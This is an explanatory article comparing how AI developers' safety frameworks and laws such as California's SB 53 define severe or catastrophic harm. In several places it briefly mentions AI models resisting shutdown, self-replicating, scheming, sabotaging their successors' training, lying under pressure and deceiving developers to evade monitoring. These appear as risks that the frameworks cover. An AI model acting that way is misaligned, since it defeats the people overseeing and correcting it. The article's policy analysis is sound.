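# Severity thresholds in AI risk frameworks

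## What a severity threshold is and what it decides

A severity threshold is the amount of harm an outcome must cause to count as severe or catastrophic. It's usually a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage, or both. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, put such figures in their safety frameworks. These frameworks describe which large-scale dangers a company watches for, how it tests new models for them, and when it will hold a model back. Legislators use similar figures to define the dangers a developer has to plan for.

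OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, states the figure in a footnote on its first page. Much of the rest of a framework like this depends on that figure, but readers can easily miss this because the tests given to models concern biology or hacking and don't include death tolls.

### Harm, probability and three kinds of threshold

Harm here means deaths, injuries, economic loss and other damage to people or society. Severity is the size of the harm, probability is the chance that it happens over a stated period or number of uses, and risk is the two taken together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition of risk from international safety standards. For example, a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a shop is a probable but trivial harm, while an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's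 help would be enormous, though presumably improbable. Benefits don't count towards risk on this definition, but they matter later, when somebody decides how much risk to accept.

Writers on AI safety use "threshold" for several different limits. A severity threshold concerns only how bad an outcome is, not what caused it or how likely it is. A thousand deaths count the same whether an AI model or a chemical leak caused them. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and a developer whose model reaches it has to put certain safeguards in place. A risk threshold limits the probability of harm of a given severity over a given time. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from US aviation regulators, whose limit on the probability of failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely is one in a billion per flight-hour.

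The names of thresholds in company documents can be misleading. OpenAI's 2023 framework had "risk thresholds" that were really levels of capability, as Koessler and colleagues point out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Meta's policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that policy, the "high" and "moderate" risk thresholds depend on how much a model helps towards carrying out a threat.

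A severity threshold defines how much harm counts as severe, not how much harm a company is willing to accept. A company can define severe harm as thousands of deaths without saying whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of them, or one in a million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI zero for a fully quantitative risk tolerance on roughly these grounds, because the company has a figure for severe harm but attaches no probability to any specific risk.

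Most AI developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk because testing what a model does is far easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this has a drawback, because developers have trouble justifying a safeguard or working out how strong it should be when it isn't tied to a concrete scenario of harm. A severity threshold can provide part of that tie, but only if the developer actually reasons from it.

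### From a number of deaths to a release decision

A hypothetical developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology and wants to release it. The developer's framework defines severe harm as 100 or more deaths from a single incident.

The company's staff first choose which risks the framework will cover. They list the bad things people might do with the model, from running scams to starting an outbreak of disease, and ask whether each could plausibly kill 100 people in one go. The outbreak could, but the scams couldn't, so the company deals with scams under its ordinary usage rules. Real developers apply other filters as well. OpenAI has five criteria. Besides being severe, the harm must have an identifiable causal path, the relevant capability must be measurable, people must be unable to bring about the same outcome with older tools, and the harm must be either immediate or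 impossible to remedy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives a similar list for the large developers that belong to the forum, but doesn't require measurability.

The next step is a threat model, which describes a causal path from the model's abilities or behaviour to the harm. (The term here covers harm that the system helps to do to the outside world, unlike in computer security, where it also covers attacks on a system.) Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute, or start from the model's abilities and ask where they might lead, and the Forum recommends doing both. In the invented case, someone with basic training in biology chooses a well-studied pathogen, obtains it, grows it and releases it in a crowded building. The pathogen doesn't pass from person to person, so the experts the developer consults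 put the likely toll at about 300. They also think that nearly everyone who tried this without AI would fail in the laboratory, because experiments go wrong and a novice can't tell why.

The developer bases its capability threshold on that last judgement. If the novice lacks an expert to ask, then the worrying capability is standing in for that expert. The developer writes that a model reaches the threshold when it gives a novice enough help, beyond what other sources offer, to make a known pathogen. OpenAI's real threshold is very close to this, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021. The number 100 does not appear in the developer's capability threshold or in the steps that follow.

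Evaluators then test the model, for example by asking it to diagnose failed laboratory procedures or by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. It can then order slower work, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model or running studies in a real laboratory. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get from it. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

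If the invented model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, but the release isn't automatically blocked. The safeguards could include training the model to refuse such requests, monitoring accounts for suspicious use, or limiting the strongest biology features to vetted researchers. The developer then has to judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is low enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats this judgement as a second threshold, which applies only to models that have already crossed the capability threshold.

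At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are adequate. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The company's leadership makes the final decision. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the standard sets no numerical limit on its probability. If the safeguards don't meet the standard, the developer improves them and repeats the assessment, or withholds the model.

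Some developers also consider marginal risk, the risk their model adds beyond that from existing tools and other developers' models. If novices can already get help with the laboratory work from a rival's model, withholding a second one prevents less harm. The Forum acknowledges in its report that this reasoning can lead to "risk creep," in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, add up to a large one.

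### What changes when the figure changes

If the invented developer raises its severity threshold from 100 deaths to 1,000 and changes nothing else, the model still gives the same answers and gets the same scores. But an attack that would kill about 300 people no longer counts as severe, so the staff leave that risk out when they choose what to cover. Nobody writes a capability threshold for it or has to test for it, and the developer can release the model without the biology safeguards. Changing the severity threshold reverses the decision even though the evaluators never work with that figure.

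A developer would probably still do something about a 300-death scenario. OpenAI notes, in the footnote that defines severe harm, that its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold. But the developer would no longer be committed to holding the model back until the safeguards are good enough, and that commitment is the main reason for having a framework.

For the risks that remain in the framework, the threshold also determines what the safeguards have to prevent. If it is 100 deaths, monitoring works if the company catches a novice before they have enough material for an attack of that size. If it is 1,000, the company could concentrate on contagious pathogens and let the model answer questions about the others. OpenAI says monitoring should stop malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". Without some figure for that scale, it's hard to see how anyone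 could judge whether a system that takes a week to flag an account is fast enough.

How closely real frameworks follow this logic is less clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths. Yet the capability threshold for novices and known pathogens is the same in both, word for word. OpenAI may believe such an attack could cause harm above either figure, or it may simply have reused the sentence. The two documents do cover different risks. OpenAI left persuasion out of the earlier one, on the ground that it didn't fit a framework built around that definition of severe harm, and the later one covers harmful manipulation. That difference may be due to the legal requirements rather than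 the lower figure.

Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers examined it and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they found no definition of severe harm. In other work, Google DeepMind had written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and had left the question to society. The reviewers answered that society has reached no consensus, so the company has to state what scale it means. To proceed, they defined severe harm as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

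The reviewers' choice of a $1 billion threshold affected what they found. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm under ordinary oversight. The reviewers responded with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, with no stealth involved. The outage is a counterexample if severe harm starts at $1 billion, but almost certainly not if it starts at OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. The reviewers' other example, a trading firm's faulty software that lost more than $460 million in 2012, falls below even their own threshold.

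### Why developers publish thresholds

A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this as an argument for setting risk thresholds in advance, and it applies about as well to severity thresholds. They add that a company with a threshold in place may still be tempted to lower its risk estimates until they meet it.

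Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

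According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company chose them. The company would continue developing a model, or deploy it, only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and a company may express its thresholds as capabilities, estimates of risk, or in other terms. The commitments don't define "severe" numerically, so a company could sign without deciding how many deaths would count as severe.

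Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a deployment. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's index in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Legislators have since built on the companies' frameworks. GovAI cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

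## How AI companies define severe harm

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to decide for themselves what "severe" meant. Some defined it by a number of deaths and an amount of financial damage, others described it without numbers, and several have since changed their definitions. The changes are easy to miss because companies often revise, and sometimes rename, the documents that contain them. Since late 2025, some companies have also had both a voluntary safety policy and a compliance framework for regulators in force.

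The compliance frameworks exist largely because of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI and xAI have both used versions of this definition.

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, in December 2023. It focused on catastrophic risk, which it defined as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or of severe harm or death to "many individuals". The framework didn't say how many people counted as "many", so a reader could take it to mean thirty or thirty thousand.

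In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI changed "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm" and replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people killed or gravely injured. The financial threshold stayed the same. Deaths and grave injuries count together, so an attack that killed 400 people and left 2,000 with permanent lung damage would qualify. OpenAI doesn't define a grave injury or require all the harm to come from one event. One passage suggests it would add up smaller harms. The company is studying models that could copy themselves and resist shutdown, and its description of that danger includes illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm.

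The definition sets a minimum, and some of the dangers in the framework far exceed it. OpenAI thinks millions of people could die if a model let experts create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. The company gives no casualty estimates for other dangers. Its list includes AI self-improvement, where models speed up AI research, because new capabilities might arrive faster than people could learn to control them. Nobody can count casualties from that directly, so OpenAI must have judged that the eventual consequences could exceed the minimum.

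Thirteen months later OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines systemic risk to include foreseeable and material risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Even if "thousands" starts at only 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" at only $100 billion, the older document's thresholds are 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for financial damage.

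When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for handling what it considers the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. In it, OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because that framework has to follow the company's own evolving practice and help advance the science.

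An event can therefore meet one definition and not the other without either being mistaken. A chemical attack that killed 70 people would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Occasionally an event meets only the Preparedness Framework's definition. An attack that gravely injured 3,000 people but killed only 30 would do so because it falls below the Frontier Governance Framework's death threshold, and so might several thousand deaths spread over many small incidents.

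It's unclear whether the lower bar has made OpenAI stricter with its models. Both documents share the threshold for novices and known pathogens, and their thresholds for novel weapons and for hacking are almost word for word the same. One would expect a $1 billion bar to include cyberattacks that a $100 billion bar leaves out, and so to require a lower capability threshold. OpenAI doesn't explain why it kept the old threshold.

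The 2026 wording also differs from the California law it is meant to satisfy. The law counts people killed or seriously injured, but OpenAI's sentence mentions only deaths. An attack that killed 20 people and blinded 200 would exceed California's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's sentence. The omission looks more like careless shortening than an attempt to narrow the duty, because OpenAI's definition is open-ended ("includes") and the company says elsewhere in the document that its term "systemic" covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. Anyone who copied only this sentence into their own framework would leave out serious injuries.

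### Anthropic's move from figures to plain meaning

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave an example of large-scale devastation: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. OpenAI later adopted similar figures.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May 2025, no longer included the figures. It repeated the promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but its glossary had no entry for "catastrophic". A model reached the main weapons threshold by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold set no minimum severity, so taken literally it covered a crude chemical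 device that could kill five people.

Anthropic kept a more specific, unpublished list of the weapons capabilities that would lead it to add stronger safeguards. In a footnote, the company said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold." It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list private was a reasonable way to avoid publishing a guide to the most dangerous weapons, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't tell how severe an attack had to be before Anthropic would act on it.

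Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, now defines its term for severe harm in words. Anthropic reserves the term for the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and declines to adopt any statutory definition. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

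The policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has a benchmark that is nearly as concrete as a number. A model reaches this threshold when it can stand in for the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons must have the potential for catastrophic harm, which a footnote defines as events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". According to Anthropic (2026), the company revised this threshold in May, in version 3.3, to better match the danger it was worried about.

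COVID-19 killed millions of people, so this benchmark is at least a thousand times higher than the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands". It has the advantage that everyone remembers the event, and it covers economic and social damage as well as deaths. But people applying it still have to decide which consequences must be comparable to those of COVID-19. A pathogen that killed 200,000 people and closed borders for a year might or might not meet the benchmark, depending on whether the assessor started from the deaths or the disruption.

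The policy's other thresholds match the definition less closely. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", with no mention of COVID-19. This category includes chemical weapons, but a nerve-agent attack that killed 2,000 people would not threaten human existence or destabilise global systems. It's hard to tell from the text whether the company intends a lower bar here than its general definition suggests or expects very few chemical attacks to qualify.

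For AI systems with goals of their own, Anthropic's criterion is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, such as a model secretly tampering with the training of its successor. The sabotage need not cause any immediate harm, and its connection to any eventual deaths could be long. A definition that required 50 deaths in a single incident would fit such cases poorly, which may be part of the appeal of relying on plain meaning.

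Anthropic published its document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. In announcing it, Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Anthropic explains in the policy that it wants to keep the document to the measures it considers most central and not expand it to address every legal obligation.

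In June 2026, a month before version 3.4, Anthropic published proposals for how governments should regulate the largest developers, recommending a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026). An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the law the company wants, but probably not under its own policy. The two positions are compatible if a law needs a threshold that courts can apply but a company deciding on its priorities does not. Anthropic doesn't make this argument explicitly.

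### xAI's changes between 2025 and 2026

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has taken three different positions in less than a year and a half. Its draft framework of February 2025 and the finished version of August both set the bar at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages. In the August text, xAI (2025) applied those figures only to attacks with weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Loss of control, the other main risk in the document, had no severity figure.

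xAI's models were supposed to apply stronger safeguards to prompts that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass violence or weapons development. xAI said it focused particularly on prompts that could lead to harm on the scale of its numerical thresholds. Nobody can tell from a prompt how many deaths it could lead to, so in practice xAI used a list of topics, such as getting around controls on restricted biological supplies or growing pathogens in animal cells. Filters monitored conversations for these topics and blocked the answers.

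xAI also had numerical conditions for release, but they measured something else. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. Neither condition depends on the number 100.

On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI changed its definition. It renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and quoted California's definition in full in a footnote (xAI, 2025). The new definition halved the number of people who had to be harmed, and added serious injuries and models that evade their developer's control or commit serious crimes without human supervision. It was narrower in other respects, because the harm had to arise from a single incident and only property damage or loss counted towards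 the monetary threshold, where the old text had just said "damages".

xAI halved its severity figure but kept its conditions for release at 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. If it had derived those conditions from the figure, the change should have led it at least to reconsider them. It may have done so and found them still adequate, but I think it's more likely that the figure described the company's concerns and had little influence on its tests.

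The version of xAI's framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 gives no figure for deaths or money, and takes much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (xAI, 2026). The company says it will check whether new areas of risk meet its "significance and severity thresholds", but doesn't give those thresholds. It also removed its limits on restricted answers and dishonesty from the text.

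In the replacement text, two sentences on how xAI judges residual risk closely match sentences in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier. They include a promise to review the "risk tiers" for each category, although xAI's framework, unlike OpenAI's, has no tables of such tiers. xAI gives no reason for removing the figures. California's definition presumably still applies to xAI as law, whether or not its framework repeats it.

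### Definitions in words at Meta and Google

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of its Frontier AI Framework, starts from a list of outcomes to prevent. Each outcome on the list must be catastrophic, which Meta defines as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". Meta argues that outcomes are a better foundation than capabilities because they change less as the technology advances. It doesn't specify a death toll, although one would suit this approach well.

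The closest Meta's framework comes is in its section on cybersecurity, where the outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". "Significant financial loss" could be a very low bar. One of Meta's scenarios is a compromise of a single organisation that might end in a ransom demand or the theft of critical intellectual property, and another is a large increase in scams such as fake romances that end in bogus investments. A loss of $50 million is significant to most companies. Meta's general definition suggests a much higher bar, since a $50 million loss is hardly devastating on a large scale, but the reader has to choose which phrase to rely on.

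For chemical and biological weapons, Meta distinguishes "medium-impact" from "high-impact" weapons but doesn't define the boundary between them. For loss of control, it lists failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor what an AI system is doing, instead of measuring harm. Meta explains that it can't foresee many of the harms that might follow, and it assumes that a system that stopped performing as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm. Defining the outcomes as failures of control makes them easier to test for but leaves their severity as an assumption.

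Google gives no figure either. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, introduces a glossary and a distinction between "severe" harm and harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary uses these terms to define two kinds of capability threshold but doesn't define the terms themselves. When a model reaches a threshold for severe harm, staff must produce a safety case before release, while a threshold for significant harm requires only a lighter assessment. Because the terms are undefined, people who agree about what a model can do could still disagree about which procedure applies.

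Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern "additional expected harm at severe scale". In its technical sense, expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths therefore has the same expected harm as a certainty of 1,000 deaths. On that reading, the threshold combines severity with probability, and a model could cross it either by making a vast attack slightly more likely or by making a smaller one much more likely. OpenAI, by contrast, defines severe harm by size alone. Google may be using the phrase loosely, however, and the difference can't be applied in practice without a figure for "severe scale".

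Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's earlier position that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe. The 2026 framework adds categories of harm but still does not settle what counts as severe.

### The definitions compared

| Document | Deaths | Injuries | Money | Qualifiers |
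|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework beta (December 2023) | "Many individuals" | Severe harm to "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Thousands, counted with injuries | Grave injuries count towards the thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage; no single-incident rule |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 | Not mentioned | $1 billion | Single incident; property damage or losses; material contribution by the model |
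| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 (September 2023) | Thousands, as an example | Not mentioned | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | AI model as direct cause |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | No figure | No figure | No figure | "Catastrophic" not in the glossary |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No figure | No figure | No figure | Plain meaning; COVID-19 benchmark for novel weapons |
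| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 | Not mentioned | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (December 2025) | More than 50, counted with injuries | Serious injuries count towards the 50 | More than $1 billion | California's definition: single incident; damage to or loss of property |
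| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) | No figure | No figure | No figure | Refers to severity thresholds without giving them |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | "Large-scale casualties" | Not separated from deaths | "Significant financial loss" | Cybersecurity outcomes only |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | No figure | No figure | No figure | "Severe" and "significant" not defined |

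The qualifiers can matter as much as the figures. Suppose a cyberattack carried out with a model's help stops card payments across a country for a week. Businesses lose $20 billion in sales, but nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks. The loss is well below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. It is far above xAI's August 2025 figure, which applies only if the attackers count as cyberterrorists. Under the California wording that xAI adopted in December, whether the attack qualifies depends on whether lost sales are a loss of property. OpenAI's phrase "property damages or losses" is ambiguous in the same way. Meta's "significant financial loss" plainly covers lost sales.

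The definitions also differ on whether they cover a scam that takes $5 billion from a million people over a year. Meta lists such scams among its catastrophic outcomes. A single-incident rule might count the scam as a million small thefts, each far below $1 billion. xAI's August definition excludes it because a scam is neither a weapon of mass destruction nor an attack on infrastructure.

### From chosen figures to statutory ones

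OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began by setting their own figures in voluntary documents, but by July 2026 only OpenAI still used its own figure. OpenAI also has a compliance document with a second, much lower figure taken from California's law. Anthropic has moved the statutory thresholds into its compliance framework, and its own policy describes severe harm in words. xAI replaced its own figure with California's, then removed that one too, in what appears to be a single document serving as both voluntary policy and compliance framework.

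The companies' stated reasons explain why the documents are separate better than they explain why the numbers are gone. Anthropic wants a policy that isn't tied to each new law, and OpenAI wants one that can change with its practice. But a company can have such a policy and still publish its own figure, as OpenAI does. Meta's reason for avoiding a toll, that some harms are too hard to foresee, is persuasive for loss of control but much less so for a chemical attack, because people have studied past cases for decades.

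Another, less flattering explanation is that a published figure lets outsiders check a company's decisions against it. Once a statute gives the regulator a figure, a company has less reason to publish its own for critics to use. None of the companies offers this explanation, and the documents can't show whether it influenced any of them.

It is safest to compare companies using documents of the same type, either compliance documents or voluntary policies. Setting OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths beside Anthropic's COVID-19 benchmark would make OpenAI look more than a hundred thousand times more cautious. Most of that gap comes from comparing a document written for regulators with one that Anthropic wrote for its own purposes.

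## How laws define catastrophic harm

OpenAI and xAI copied their figures of 50 people and $1 billion from a sentence in California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since enacted almost the same sentence. It also sets conditions about foresight, causation and the model's behaviour, which summaries of these laws tend to leave out. A disaster can far exceed both figures and still fail one of these conditions.

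The statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things the statute lists, and the definition has several exclusions.

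### SB 53 element by element

Because SB 53 defines a risk, its definition applies before anybody gets hurt. "Foreseeable" excludes disasters that no competent person would have thought of, and "material" excludes remote possibilities, but the statute attaches no probability to either word. Most people would call a risk material if a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping somebody kill 10,000 people. They would probably disagree about a chance of 1 in 10 million. SB 53 therefore has a severity threshold but no risk threshold, and the developer has to judge for itself whether such a risk is material.

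The model has to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. This matters because in many of the scenarios people worry about, a human does the killing. The definitions don't explain what "materially contribute" means. If a group with its own trained chemist uses a model to proofread its notes and then kills 80 people, the model contributed something, but probably not materially. If the chemist had been stuck for months until the model solved the problem, the contribution was material on any sensible reading. Real cases are likely to fall between these two.

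An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Evaluators' comparisons of novices with and without a model provide direct evidence of that difference in difficulty. The final bill replaced this test with "caused or materially enabled", which is closer to SB 53's wording and harder to measure.

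Deaths and serious injuries both count toward the threshold of more than 50, so an attack that killed 5 people and blinded 46 would qualify. People often leave out the injuries when they shorten the definition. For example, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the threshold in its opening summary as more than 50 deaths, although it quotes the full wording on the next page. The definitions don't say how bad an injury must be to count as serious.

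Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency should count as well as wrecked machinery, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't. If a model's cyberattack cut a company's market value by $5 billion and destroyed $200 million of equipment, only the $200 million would count. It is less clear whether lost sales count. The same committee's July 2025 analysis shows that the bill still referred to damage to "rights in money or property" at that point, which might have covered a wider range of financial losses.

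California's $1 billion threshold is also fixed, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its figure for inflation every year. Inflation will therefore slowly lower California's threshold in real terms. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2036 will buy what about $740 million buys now.

The July 2025 version of the single-incident rule allowed the harm to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text keeps only "single incident". Suppose a model steals $30 million from each of 50 banks over a month. The thefts total $1.5 billion and clearly form one scheme, but a developer could argue that they were 50 incidents, each far too small to count. The rule's effect on harm spread across many people is a larger problem. The sentence's grammar leaves some doubt about whether the rule applies to deaths or only to property, but the committee's September analysis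 applies it to both.

Finally, the model itself must do one of these things:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, in either case with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

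The committee explains that each of these used to require an expert. It was following the advice of a working group that Newsom appointed after his veto. The group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

This list probably excludes more disasters than the figures do. If a gang uses a model to write code that shuts down a hospital network and 60 patients die, the second item doesn't apply because people directed the attack. The July text would have covered this case because it included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text covers assistance with weapons but not with cyberattacks.

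Accidents mostly fall outside the list too. If a model that runs part of a power grid fails in a heatwave and 90 people die, nobody has carried out an attack, the model hasn't evaded anyone's control, and murder and assault generally require intent. SB 1047 covered more, because it included conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence. Both versions compare the model with a human criminal, so courts don't have to decide whether software can commit a crime, but they must still decide what stands in for the criminal's state of mind.

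The first exclusion covers information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer can use this exclusion if its model only repeated a textbook, but not on the ground that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. That makes the law stricter than the marginal-risk reasoning some companies use, and it removes one possible cause of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

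SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The software exclusion seems to add little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The definition covers only frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A specialised model that designs proteins is outside the law, even if it could help kill many people. Legislators found in the act that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

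### What the definition triggers

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that poses such a risk. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using models internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

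The statutory definition determines what a company must write about, but the company decides how dangerous a model must be before it adds safeguards. The Assembly committee acknowledges that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures.

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and there is no penalty for the catastrophe itself. If a model contributed to 500 deaths but its developer had kept to its framework and reported on time, the developer would owe nothing under these penalty provisions, though victims might still sue under ordinary liability law.

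SB 1047's definition carried greater legal consequences than SB 53's. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. According to the Assembly committee, fines for a model that caused death, injury or damage could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for repeat offences. New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature first passed it, also barred large developers from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A borderline case under either definition could have stopped a release, whereas under SB 53 it mainly affects whether the company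 has to discuss the risk in its documents.

### Incidents that need no casualty count

Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not require more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

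Theft or alteration of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The same is true of a loss of control over a model. A single minor injury is enough in both cases. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring is reportable without any injury, provided that it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The duty to report deception therefore depends on the severity threshold, but only through a judgement about what might happen later.

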